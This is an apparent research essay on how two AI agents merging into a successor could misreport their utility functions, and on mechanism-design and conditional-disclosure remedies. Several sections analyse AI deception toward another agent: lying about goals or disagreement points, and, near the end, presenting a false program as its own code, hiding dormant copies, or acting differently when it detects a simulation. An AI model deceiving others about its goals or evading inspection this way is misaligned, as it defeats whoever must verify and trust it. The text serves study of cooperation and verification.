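
The study also suggests proposing the reverse deal as a countermeasure. The man could offer to take the apples and leave the woman the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind. The same test works on B when it claims almost the same tastes as A. The Nash solution gives B all the energy and nearly 3/8 of the matter. A can propose to take that bundle itself and leave B the other 5/8 of the matter, perhaps with a little extra. A gets about 0.5 either way, and B should be happy to accept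 if its reported utilities are true. But B's true utility would fall from about 0.87 to little more than 0.125, so B must either refuse, which reveals the lie, or accept that loss.

### The lasting cost of a lie inside a merged agent

When two agents trade, a lie about preferences has no further effect once the goods change hands. B takes its energy and its sixth of the matter and uses them as it really wants. In a merger, B shuts down and the successor keeps maximising the utility function that B reported. B can calculate in advance what its lie will do in the situations it foresees. In all others, the successor will act on the wrong preferences for B, and B will no longer be there to correct it.

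Suppose B claimed 0.6 for matter and 0.4 for energy, and the successor later discovers a process that turns one unit of energy into 0.7 units of matter. Under the reported values, the energy the successor holds for B's purposes is worth 0.4, and the matter it could make from that energy is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the successor converts all of the energy. Even if it devotes all the new matter to B's purposes, B's true utility falls from 0.83 to 0.17. If B had been honest, the successor would have kept the energy, and B's utility would have stayed at 0.8. Since the lie gained B only 0.03, it was worth telling only if the chance of such a discovery was below about 5%.

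A bigger lie would lead the successor to accept worse trades for B. If B had claimed 0.79 for matter, the successor would convert B's energy at any rate better than 0.27 units of matter per unit of energy. The milder lies in Crawford and Varian's model can also do lasting harm to the liar. The party whose true utility is the square root of its share raised that share from a third to a half by claiming to be indifferent to risk. A successor that accepted the claim would stake the whole half on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it. The party's true expected utility would then be 0.51, less than the 0.58 it would have had by reporting honestly and receiving a third.

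The extreme lie in Armstrong's worst case is the most fragile. B has reported that one exact division is good and that all others are equally terrible. If an accident destroys a little of the energy, that division is no longer possible. B's reported utility is then the same for every remaining division, so the successor chooses by A's utility alone and gives everything to A.

The honest party, A, may also suffer from later surprises. After B claims 0.6, the Nash weights make the successor value extra matter equally whether it goes to A's purposes or B's. If the successor then finds more matter, it has no reason to favour A, although A truly values matter four times as much as B does.

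B could try to limit the damage by lying only about its tastes for the resources on the table. It would then have to foresee which later choices the lie would affect, and A might wonder why B's tastes should change so abruptly outside the present deal. It would be simpler for B to lie about the disagreement point. If B reports its tastes honestly but persuades A that it would get 0.7 without a deal, when it would really get nothing, the Nash solution gives B a quarter of the matter and all the energy. B's true utility is then 0.85, and A's is 0.6. B gains more this way than by claiming a value of 0.6 for matter, and the successor still inherits B's true tastes. The prospect of a permanent merger therefore does little to discourage an agent from bluffing about how well it could do alone, although it does discourage lies about what the agent wants.

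## Rules that make honesty pay, and what they cost

Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, an agent can often gain by lying about its utility function. Economists who work on mechanism design have found rules that remove this incentive, but most of these rules make the parties give up part of what an honest merger would have produced.

### The revelation principle

Two AIs could bargain in many ways, such as exchanging offers, submitting sealed bids or taking turns making threats. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to study each procedure separately. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, there is a rule under which each side reports its utility function, honesty is each side's best choice, and the outcomes are the same.

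Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) give the argument in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. Suppose each side has a strategy for the original procedure, and neither would gain by changing its own. Suppose also that a machine has both strategies. Each side privately tells the machine its utility function. The machine works out what each side would have done in the original procedure, bluffs included, and carries out the result. If a side could gain by lying to the machine, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if it had different preferences. That contradicts the assumption that neither side would gain by changing its strategy.

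Their main example has a seller who owns an object and a buyer who wants it. Each values the object at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and knows only its own value. Both name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value s asks for ⅔s + ¼, and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + 1/12. A seller with value 0.2 therefore asks for 0.38, a buyer with value 0.8 offers 0.62, and they trade at 0.50. In the honest version of this game, the two sides report their values instead of naming prices. They trade if b exceeds s by at least ¼, at a price of (s + b + 0.5)/3. For values of 0.2 and 0.8, the price is again 0.50. The seller has no reason to exaggerate its value, because the formula already includes the best exaggeration.

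The principle also holds for strategyproof rules, where honesty is best whatever the other side does. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* credits that version to Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson. In both versions, no procedure can reach an outcome that honest rules cannot.

A proposal from forum discussions of AI resembles the machine in this argument. It concerned one powerful AI that must find a compromise among its many users' wishes. Each user would get a virtual "AI lawyer" that submits whatever report serves that user best. Users could then tell their lawyers the truth, and skilled bluffers would have no advantage. The proposer accepted that the result would fall short of the ideal bargaining solution.

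The objection was that the lawyers inherit their clients' reasons to lie. A lawyer would falsely claim that its client prefers death to some outcomes, because this removes those outcomes from the list of acceptable deals. When all the lawyers do this, sometimes no acceptable deal is left. If everyone dies when the lawyers fail to agree, the chance of that can't be zero. Making failure milder would lead the lawyers to bluff more and fail more often. The same thing happens to the buyer and seller. If the seller's value is 0.6 and the buyer's is 0.7, the seller's lawyer asks for 0.65 and the buyer's lawyer offers 0.55, so there is no sale, even though both clients were honest with their lawyers and would have benefited from a sale.

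Lawyers would still have one advantage in a merger. They know their clients' true utility functions and could pass them to the successor once the bargaining was over. The successor could then manage each side's share by its real preferences, so a lie would affect only the division.

### Rules under which no lie ever pays

Strategyproof rules offer the strongest protection, because an agent can see that honesty is best without knowing anything about the other side. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that few such rules exist. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) deals with voting systems that don't use chance. If each voter ranks the alternatives and such a system selects one, then by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem the system sometimes rewards a false ranking, or guarantees one particular voter their first choice, or can never produce more than two outcomes.

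Chance makes more strategyproof rules possible. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives the example of putting everyone's ballot in a hat, drawing one, and adopting its first choice. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. Another method is to draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them. The paper proves that every strategyproof system is a lottery over rules that are each either one-person, meaning only one voter's ballot has any influence, or two-outcome, meaning the result is always one of two fixed alternatives.

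This theorem covers ballots that rank the alternatives without ties. Merging AIs would report utility functions, which also include how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) covers this case because it allows the parties to send any kind of message. If a procedure gives every party, whatever its utilities, a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, it is again a lottery over one-person and two-outcome rules.

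The 1978 theorem assumes a finite number of alternatives and messages, whereas matter and energy can be divided in infinitely many ways. If every share were rounded to the nearest hundredth, there would be 10,201 possible divisions and the theorem would apply. Using a procedure with infinitely many outcomes would not help, because *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Infinite Sets of Outcomes* (Codognato, 2007) proves that no such procedure can have the property.

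The 1977 paper shows that only lotteries over dictators remain if there are at least three alternatives and the rule must also never select one when everybody prefers another. The fair version for two agents is random dictatorship, where a coin toss decides whose utility function the successor maximises. In the matter-and-energy example, the winner takes everything and gets a utility of 1 while the loser gets 0, so each agent's expected utility is 0.5, compared with 0.8 from an honest merger.

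Gibbard proves that for every lottery over dictators, there are some preferences under which both agents would prefer a compromise to the lottery. If A dictates with probability p, for example, a compromise might be worth slightly more than p to A and slightly more than 1 − p to B. Only a rule with one permanent dictator avoids this problem for all preferences.

How much the two sides lose under random dictatorship depends on what they want. Dai's paperclip and staple maximisers each need most of the universe, so they could not have compromised anyway. The loss is large when each side could have given up something it hardly values in return for something it values a lot.

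Some wasteful rules do better than random dictatorship. Suppose A and B start with an even split of both resources. A coin toss selects one of two swaps: A gives its energy for B's matter, or A gives its matter for B's energy. The swap goes ahead only if both accept. Honesty is always best, because each agent only accepts or refuses a single exchange. A and B accept the first swap, which gives them 0.8 each, and refuse the second, which leaves them with 0.5 each. Each agent's expected utility is 0.65, but half the time they keep the even split, which both could improve on.

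Gibbard's theorems apply when the parties may have any preferences. If everybody knows in advance that both agents value matter and energy in proportion to the amount, a better rule is possible. Each agent states which resource it values more. If the answers differ, each agent gets all of the resource it named, and if they are the same, the agents split both resources evenly. Neither agent can gain by lying, and A and B get 0.8 each, as in the honest merger.

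This rule loses value when both agents prefer the same resource to different degrees. If B really valued matter at 0.6, the rule would give both agents 0.5, whereas the Nash solution would give A 0.67 and B 0.5. The rule also stops being strategyproof if an agent might have more unusual tastes. Suppose an agent most wants all the energy, but would rather have all the matter than half of each. It would ask for matter if it expected the other agent to ask for energy. Strategyproofness therefore sacrifices much less value when each agent can rule out most utility functions for the other in advance. Gibbard's theorems apply to two AIs that might want anything at all.

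### What honest trade costs a buyer and a seller

Incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement. Honesty only has to be each side's best choice when the other side is honest, given its beliefs about the other side. Many more rules meet this requirement, but Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that even in the simplest kind of trade, none of them captures all the gains.

Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each party knows its own valuation and regards the other's as random. The two valuations are independent, every value in each party's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure that a trade would be worthwhile. Both parties are risk-neutral and can pay in money. Either can refuse to take part after learning its own valuation, so the rule must not leave either expecting a loss, whatever its valuation. Under these conditions, no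 incentive-compatible rule can always transfer the object when the buyer values it more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy.

A rule can make both parties honest and still complete every worthwhile trade if the buyer pays the seller's reported valuation and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither party's report affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie. But each party then gains the full difference between the two valuations, and the trade creates that amount only once, so an outsider must subsidize the trade by the same amount. No other fully efficient rule needs a smaller average subsidy.

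When both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the buyer's is higher half the time, and the average gap in those cases is 1/3. Full efficiency would therefore produce an expected gain of ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. The required subsidy is also 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the parties have to give up some trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, under any incentive-compatible rule that nobody would refuse, the average gap between the two valuations among completed trades must be at least ½. Trading whenever the buyer's valuation is higher gives an average of only ⅓, so the rule has to exclude trades with small gaps. The best rule excludes those with a gap below ¼, which raises the average to exactly ½. A trade then happens with probability 9/32, and the expected gain is 9/32 × ½ = 9/64, or about 84% of the 1/6 expected from trading whenever the buyer's valuation is higher.

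The parties miss 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones that would gain them the least. They miss exactly the same trades in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, where both sides exaggerate. That game is therefore as efficient as any procedure can be in this case, and a rule that made the parties honest would not produce more trade.

In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) extend the theorem and find that the most efficient rule always favours the status quo when valuations are uniformly distributed. If the status quo for two AIs is staying separate, they would sometimes stay separate even though a merger would benefit both.

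A few of the theorem's conditions could easily fail for AIs. If the ranges of valuations don't overlap, trade is certain to be worthwhile, and a fixed price between the ranges is efficient and leaves neither side with a reason to lie. In the matter-and-energy example, both agents get nothing without a deal, so both will accept an even split whatever their tastes. Private information won't stop them from merging, but it can make them lose the extra gains from giving each resource to the agent that values it more.

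Full efficiency is also possible in some cases where valuations can take only a few values. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability ½. At a fixed price of 2, they trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. The theorem applies again if every value in the two ranges has even a tiny probability density, although the parties would probably lose very little.

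The theorem also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to a party however much money the party has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that without this assumption there can be a fully efficient rule that uses chance to decide who gets the object when the parties value it about equally. The theorem further assumes that neither side can prove its valuation, which conditional disclosure would change.

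Whether efficient trade is possible also depends on who owns what at the start. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties who trade two different assets and can pay each other money. When the assets are worth more together than apart, efficient trade is impossible if one party owns both, for the same reason as with a single object. It can be possible if each party owns one, because completing the pair may be worth much more to one party than the single asset is to the other.

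The results reverse for assets worth less together than apart. Efficiency is then possible only if one party owns both, and the proof relies on cases where a second asset can be a burden, like a patent with maintenance fees. Two AIs that each control half of something useful only as a whole would be well placed to reach an efficient deal if they had some equivalent of money.

### Myerson's bargaining solution

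Many incentive-compatible rules exist for any problem, and some favour one side. The parties therefore need a way to choose among them, just as they needed a bargaining solution to choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalises the Nash solution to make this choice. He derives the new solution from three axioms, including a version of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives and a random-dictatorship axiom. The latter roughly means that if a coin toss over who chooses the rule would be efficient, its result counts as a fair settlement.

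The solution is an incentive-compatible rule that is both fair and efficient when measured in "virtual utility", a deliberately distorted version of what each side wants. The buyer-and-seller case shows how the distortion works. A buyer who values the object highly is tempted to pretend that its valuation is lower. To discourage this, the rule treats buyers with low valuations as if their valuations were lower still, which makes them less likely to get the object. Sellers with high valuations get the opposite treatment. Under the most efficient rule for the uniform case, the virtual valuations are

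buyer: (4b − 1)/3  seller: 4s/3

and the object changes hands when the buyer's virtual valuation is higher. A buyer with a value of 0.7 counts as 0.6, and a seller with a value of 0.6 counts as 0.8, so they don't trade. A buyer with the maximum value of 1 counts as exactly 1, because no other buyer would gain by exaggerating up to that level.

de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, illustrate the fairness part of the solution with a laptop maker and a chip supplier who share a profit. Each side's technology is either old or new, with equal probability, and only that side knows which. The profit is $15 million if both are new, $9 million if only the laptop's other components are new, and $12 million if those components are old. The supplier is averse to risk, so the Nash solution gives it a third of whatever profit results.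 But applying the Nash solution separately to each case exposes the supplier to a risk that the laptop maker could bear at no cost.

Under Harsanyi and Selten's earlier extension of Nash's theory, the supplier would receive $4 million in every case. Under Myerson's solution, adapted to this setting, it receives $4.5 million for a new chip and $3.5 million for an old one, in each case a third of the average profit with that chip. De Clippel and colleagues model bargaining in which both sides make offers and can insist on their own terms at some risk of failure. They find that efficient agreements approach Myerson's solution as that risk shrinks.

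Their result requires each side's private information to become public or verifiable by the time the parties carry out the deal. That is reasonable for a chip, because everyone will see whether it is new. Running a merged agent would not by itself show whether B had reported its real utility function.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* also treats compromise between agents with unknown values as a bargaining problem with private information, and it uses a version of the Nash solution similar to Harsanyi and Selten's. All these solutions start from probabilities for the goals each side might have. Two companies can estimate these from past dealings, but it is unclear how two AIs of unfamiliar design would arrive at probabilities they both accept, and they might have to bargain over those too.

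Virtual utilities would also change what kind of agent the parties build. An incentive-compatible deal may require the successor to forgo some exchanges that would benefit both parties, even after honest reports have revealed them. A successor of the kind Harsanyi's theorem describes would make those exchanges anyway. The parties would foresee this and no longer have a reason to be honest, so they would have to build a successor that keeps to the wasteful terms.

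### Side payments

Much of mechanism design relies on money. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, describe payments that make honesty optimal and the outcome efficient. Each party receives a payment that rises with the benefit its report is expected to bring the others. Since the party also cares about its own benefit, it gains most when the total benefit is largest, and an honest report achieves that. The other parties fund the payment, so the group needs no outside subsidy and no money leaves it.

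With a buyer and a seller whose valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, the buyer could pay the seller

¼ + (b² − s²)/2

whether or not the object changes hands, and the object would go to whoever reported the higher valuation. Honesty is optimal for both, and each expects to gain 1/12 on average before learning its own valuation. Together they gain the full 1/6.

This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because some parties would refuse to take part. A seller with a valuation of 1 never sells and still expects to pay out 1/12. Sellers with valuations above 0.59 and buyers with valuations below 0.41 expect to lose. The rule works only if the parties commit before they know their valuations, or if they would lose something by walking away.

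AIs that would go to war without an agreement may well lose by walking away. If the same buyer and seller would each lose at least 1/12 by fighting, every type of buyer and seller would accept the rule. In effect, the resources they save by not fighting provide the subsidy required by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. But both sides must know how large that saving is. If each has private information about how well it would do in a war, it could lie about that too.

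The lack of money is a more basic obstacle, because the payments must be in something that both sides value in proportion to the amount. If the payments were in energy, A could owe up to four units for all the matter, since it values matter four times as much as energy, but only one unit of energy exists. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also assume that everyone knows what everyone else believes, and that a party can't learn anything about the other's preferences from its own. They call the combination "rather restrictive". The second assumption may fail for two AIs that learned from similar data, since each might infer quite a lot about the other from its own goals.

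### Agreeing before anyone knows their own goals

If the parties agree early enough, nobody can refuse because of private information. The payments just described then achieve full efficiency, provided the parties can use money. In *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992) study two parties who divide several goods without money. They find that inducing honesty usually still requires giving up some efficiency.

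In the paper's illustration, A and B agree on how to divide some food and athletic supplies before A privately learns A's own tastes. A may turn out to love both, especially the athletic supplies, or to want both only mildly and prefer the food. To maximize total benefit, the agreement should give A nearly everything in the first case and very little in the second. But then A would always claim to love both. The agreement therefore has to give an enthusiastic A less than this ideal split would, and a lukewarm A more, until a lukewarm A has no reason to pretend.

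Holding back the goods that a liar would want most deters lying with the least loss of efficiency. An enthusiastic A should receive less food than an efficient division would provide, because food tempts a lukewarm A to lie. B and an enthusiastic A could then often both gain by trading. But if they are free to trade, a lukewarm A can foresee this, lie, and receive the food after all. Pratt and Zeckhauser conclude that the best agreement requires "binding commitments against recontracting".

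A merger could provide such a commitment unusually well, because the original agents shut down and the successor can be built to refuse any revision. The timing is harder to arrange, because two AIs that are ready to merge already know what they want. Their developers might have signed an agreement before training them, while the AIs' goals were still uncertain, but the AIs would later have to be bound by an agreement that their developers made.

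### Linking many decisions

Lying about a thousand decisions leaves a pattern, even though a lie about any one of them may be impossible to detect. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein used this idea in 2007 to design rules for parties who face many separate decisions. Figueroa and Skreta explain that such rules rely on the law of large numbers and come close to full efficiency when there are enough independent decisions.

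The rules limit how often each party can claim to care strongly. Suppose that two parties face 100 decisions, and everyone knows that each party has a 50% chance of caring strongly about any one of them. Each party must then claim to care strongly about exactly 50. To exaggerate its interest in one decision, it must play down its interest in another, and it does best to use its claims on the decisions it really cares about. The number it really cares about is likely to be close to 50, so an honest party rarely has to misreport its preferences much.

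Although a merged agent would make an enormous number of decisions, its parents' preferences about them would not be independent, so this approach could not rely on the law of large numbers. An AI that wants energy will want it in nearly every decision, because all its preferences follow from the same utility function. A thousand decisions therefore reveal little more about its goals than one does.

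Rationing also requires the parties to agree on how often an honest party would make each claim. In the matter-and-energy example, each agent's claimed values must add up to 1, which is a simple ration, but B could still gain by lying. Linking might work better for AIs whose goals have many unrelated parts, if each side had good statistics on how strongly such agents usually care about each part.

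### When the parties know each other but the arbitrator does not

All the rules so far assume that each side is unsure what the other wants. But two AIs might know each other well, while the mechanism that computes the merger has only their reports. The liars in Armstrong's worst cases exploit what they know about the other side's goals, but mutual knowledge also lets the other side recognise the lie.

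Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, use that knowledge to design procedures with several stages, where each party chooses its move by working out what everyone would do in the later stages. If there is at least one good that the parties can own privately, such procedures can achieve almost any choice of outcomes in three stages, and under reasonable conditions they work with only two parties.

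A simple procedure of this kind for A and B might run as follows:

1. B reports how much it values matter and energy.
2. A accepts the report or challenges it.
3. If A challenges, B pays a fine and then chooses between half the matter and half the energy.

Suppose B has claimed to value the matter at 0.6. If that were true, B would choose the offered matter, worth 0.3 to it, over the offered energy, worth 0.2. But the offered matter is actually worth only 0.1 to B, and the energy 0.4. B has already paid the fine and gains nothing by keeping up the pretence, so it takes the energy. That choice exposes the lie, and A collects the fine. If B had chosen the matter, A would have paid a fine for a false accusation, so A challenges only lies. B foresees this and tells the truth at the start. To catch smaller lies, the procedure can offer other amounts, chosen so that the true and claimed values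 lead to different choices.

If everything goes as planned, neither agent pays a fine and each gets 0.8. For the fines to be credible, both agents must first place enough resources under the procedure's control. Each must also trust the other to act rationally at every stage, because if B spitefully took the matter, A would pay a fine for an accurate accusation.

Most importantly, A must know B's true utility function well enough to risk a challenge. If A only suspects that B is exaggerating, it may prefer to accept a slightly worse deal. A therefore needs evidence about B's utility function from a source other than B's report.

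## Inspecting the other agent and disclosing on condition

Software agents might be able to show each other their code or internal state, while human negotiators can't open their minds for inspection. If A could read B's true utility function, they would not need rules that waste value to keep B honest. However, B may not want A to look, and A may not be able to tell whether it is looking at the real B.

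### Why an agent might hide a true fact

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight. War destroys resources, so under broad conditions some peaceful division is better for both sides than fighting. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same model to conflict between AIs and humans. In Goldstein's example, a side with an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the resources expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total. If both sides agree on those odds, any division that gives each of them more than 0.4 is better for both than war. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely when one side is an AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and bluffing works better when there is more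 uncertainty.

The two sides could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that they often don't, because each wants a good deal as well as peace. A state that gains by seeming strong will claim to be strong whether or not it is, so its rival learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and largely ignored the warning.

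Evidence is more convincing than a claim, but showing it can destroy the advantage it proves. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan would have accepted a compromise, and Russia might have offered one if it had known the real odds. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced those odds, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have helped Russia prepare.

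Contributors to LessWrong described the same difficulty for AIs. One AI demands a larger share because it has a hidden advantage in war, and the other asks for proof, but proving the advantage would forfeit it. One contributor suggested that the two could first agree on a way to check the advantage, with the second AI bound in advance to concede a larger share if the check succeeds. Critics replied that even mentioning a hidden advantage reveals something, and that the second AI might have to expose its own secrets to prove that it is bound. The advantage might even be a way to cheat on such commitments. One critic suspected that two agents who knew too little about each other to bargain would also know too little to agree on a checking procedure, and wanted to see a formal model.

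### When voluntary disclosure is enough

An agent will sometimes disclose its private information without any promise in return, because staying silent would count against it. Suppose that a country's chance of winning a war is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, with equal probability. Only the country knows which, but it can prove the figure without any loss to itself, and its rival knows that it can. If the country always stayed silent, the rival would assume the average, 0.5. A country with a 0.7 chance would therefore do better to prove its figure. The rival would then assume an average of 0.4 for a silent country, so a country with a 0.5 chance would prove its figure too. Only a country with a 0.3 chance has no reason to disclose, and the rival can infer its figure from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the argument in 1981.

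Unravelling would protect A in the matter-and-energy example if everyone knew A's utility function, the parties used the Nash solution, and B could prove its own utility function. A could then treat a silent B as valuing matter at 0.5 or less, and so keep all the matter. If B really valued matter at 0.6, it would prove this and receive a sixth of the matter. The actual B, which values matter at 0.2, gains nothing by proving its utility function, because it gets the energy and a utility of 0.8 either way.

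This reasoning fails if A is unsure whether B can prove its utility function, because an honest B might be silent only because it has no proof. It can also fail if producing a proof takes substantial resources. The reasoning also assumes that A will not use the information to drive a harder bargain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where the party that receives the information also sets the terms. A buyer who proves to such a seller that an object is worth 0.8 to it can expect a price of 0.8, and so gains nothing. In some equilibria, the party with the information ends up worse off than if it could not prove anything.

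Proof may also expose more than the agent wants to show. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Country 2 has either a weak or a strong army, and it has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain by attacking the weak point but lose more by attacking the other place, so it will not attack on a guess. If country 2 lets inspectors in to assess its army, they will also discover the weak point.

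Suppose that a weak army would win with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.7, that the territory is worth 1, and that war costs each side 0.1. A weak country 2 would accept any offer of at least 0.2, and a strong one would insist on 0.6. A formula in an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), implies that country 1 will offer only 0.2 if it thinks the chance of a strong army is below two thirds. A strong country 2 will refuse and fight. If it let the inspectors in, country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6 but would also attack the weak point. Suppose that the attack gains country 1 0.1 and costs country 2 0.2. These are the results when country 2's army is strong:

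| Arrangement | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, so the countries fight | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Disclosure without conditions | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Disclosure on condition of an offer of 0.7 and no attack | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If country 2 is strong, it prefers war to unconditional disclosure, but both countries prefer conditional disclosure to war. If the inspectors could measure the army without finding the weak point, country 2 could invite them in without conditions. The problem may be worse for AIs, because a neural network that reveals its parameters to prove one fact may be unable to avoid revealing everything else it knows.

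Unravelling can fail even when proof is free and exposes nothing else. The earlier version describes an auction in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize. If the firms' valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which neither reveals its valuation, and a firm that values the prize at 0.8 expects to gain 0.32. If both disclosed their valuations, the firm with the lower one could stay out and the other could win with a token bid, so a firm with a valuation of 0.8 would expect to gain nearly 0.64. Claims without proof wouldn't achieve this, because the firm with the lower valuation would overstate it.

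### A device that discloses on condition

Conditional disclosure extends program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that read each other's code. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) credits Moshe Tennenholtz with introducing this definition in 2004. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If either player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect, so neither gains by switching.

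DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information, which they call a player's type. For a merging AI, the type could include its utility function and its military strength. The game has four steps:

1. Each player learns its own type.
2. Both players submit a commitment device, which can read the other player's device.
3. Each device decides whether to disclose its owner's type to the other player.
4. Each device chooses an action, which can depend on any type disclosed to it and on a random signal that both sides can see.

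The signal lets the players carry out lotteries. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, both players use the same device. If a device faces a copy of itself, it discloses its owner's type and carries out an agreed deal, which can depend on both types. Otherwise, it discloses nothing and punishes the other player.

Their folk theorem (a result showing how wide a range of outcomes can be stable) states that such devices can support a deal in equilibrium if and only if the deal is feasible and interim individually rational. The second condition means that a player that knows its own type, but not the other's, must expect at least as much from the deal as it could get against the worst punishment. The punisher doesn't know the type of the player it is punishing, so a single punishment has to work against every possible type. The punished player must also remain uncertain about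 the punisher's type, so the device reveals nothing to a player that deviates.

These conditions do not include incentive compatibility, which caused the waste in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Under the best rule without disclosure, a seller who valued an object at 0.6 and a buyer who valued it at 0.7 failed to trade. With conditional disclosure, both can reveal their valuations and trade at 0.65. Buyers and sellers can complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. The buyer would still like the seller to believe that the object is worth only 0.61 to the buyer, but the deal sets the price from the disclosed valuation, and the buyer can disclose only the true one. Similarly, A and B could reveal their utility functions, apply the Nash solution and get 0.8 each, with no deal as the punishment for refusing.

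The theorem doesn't determine which of these deals the parties reach. A device that proposes the Nash solution will punish one that proposes a different division, even if both owners are willing to be honest. The parties therefore still have to bargain over the deal or build devices that can accept several.

### How the conditions avoid going in a circle

If A discloses only after B does, and B only after A does, neither will ever disclose. The devices in the folk theorem avoid this by checking whether their texts are the same, so neither has to work out what the other will do. But separately developed AIs are unlikely to submit identical code, and even a trivial difference would trigger the punishment.

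Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program for the prisoner's dilemma. With a small probability ε, it cooperates whatever the other program does. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and each earlier one then copies that choice. If ε is 0.01, the chain has about 100 levels on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that the program is easy to implement and can handle opponents whose code is hard to interpret, because it only has to run them.

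DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt this program to private information. When two players use it, A's program chooses its action as follows:

1. It simulates B's program to see whether B would disclose its type. If not, it punishes B.
2. If B would disclose, then with probability ε A's program carries out its part of the deal without checking further.
3. Otherwise it simulates B's choice of action as well, and carries out its part only if B would do the same.

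A related routine determines whether A discloses its type. With probability ε, A discloses unconditionally. Otherwise, A discloses only if the simulated B would disclose in return and play its part of the equilibrium.

The deal depends on B's type, which is private, so A can't cooperate unconditionally with B until it knows that type. The programs therefore share a random number for each level of simulation, so that copies of the program always cooperate unconditionally at the same levels. Two such levels in a row are enough to stop the chain of simulations, and they are certain to occur eventually. B might submit a different kind of program, so A's program sometimes runs a shortened version of B's that has to stop as soon as it calls another program. The programs can't detect which level they are on, since a program that could would be able to cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real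 game.

Because the program sometimes cooperates without checking, a cheat can exploit it slightly. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the expected gain from cheating is at most

u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

where u is the largest payoff in the game. With ε at 0.01, that is about 2% of u. A smaller ε reduces the possible gain but lengthens the simulations. The program also has a small chance of punishing an opponent that would have cooperated.

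### Whether the disclosed program is the one that runs

All of these results depend on each side being able to check what the other discloses. In the model, an agent may keep its type secret but cannot disclose a false one. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent would have trouble showing that the code it shares governs its behaviour. They describe their framework as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution can meet.

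Forum contributors have raised this objection. B could write a program with agreeable goals and present it as its own code. Even if A ran the program and it behaved as promised, A would not know whether the same program controls B's resources. Even if the program were a true copy, other versions of B could exist elsewhere, including some switched off until a certain date. If B's real program can tell that it is in a simulation, it may also act differently there.

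Others have suggested ways for A to check that B is running the program it disclosed. A could attach instruments to B's processors, copy the contents of their memory and reconstruct the running program. It could also audit detailed logs, or compare B's behaviour over time with the predictions of the disclosed code. Such checks may show that the disclosed program is running, but not that nothing else is. One contributor proposed that A give B difficult calculations with easily checked answers, to use up all the computing power that the disclosed program doesn't need. That works only if A knows how much computing power B has and how efficiently B can use it, because B could hide a machine or a faster method of doing the calculations.

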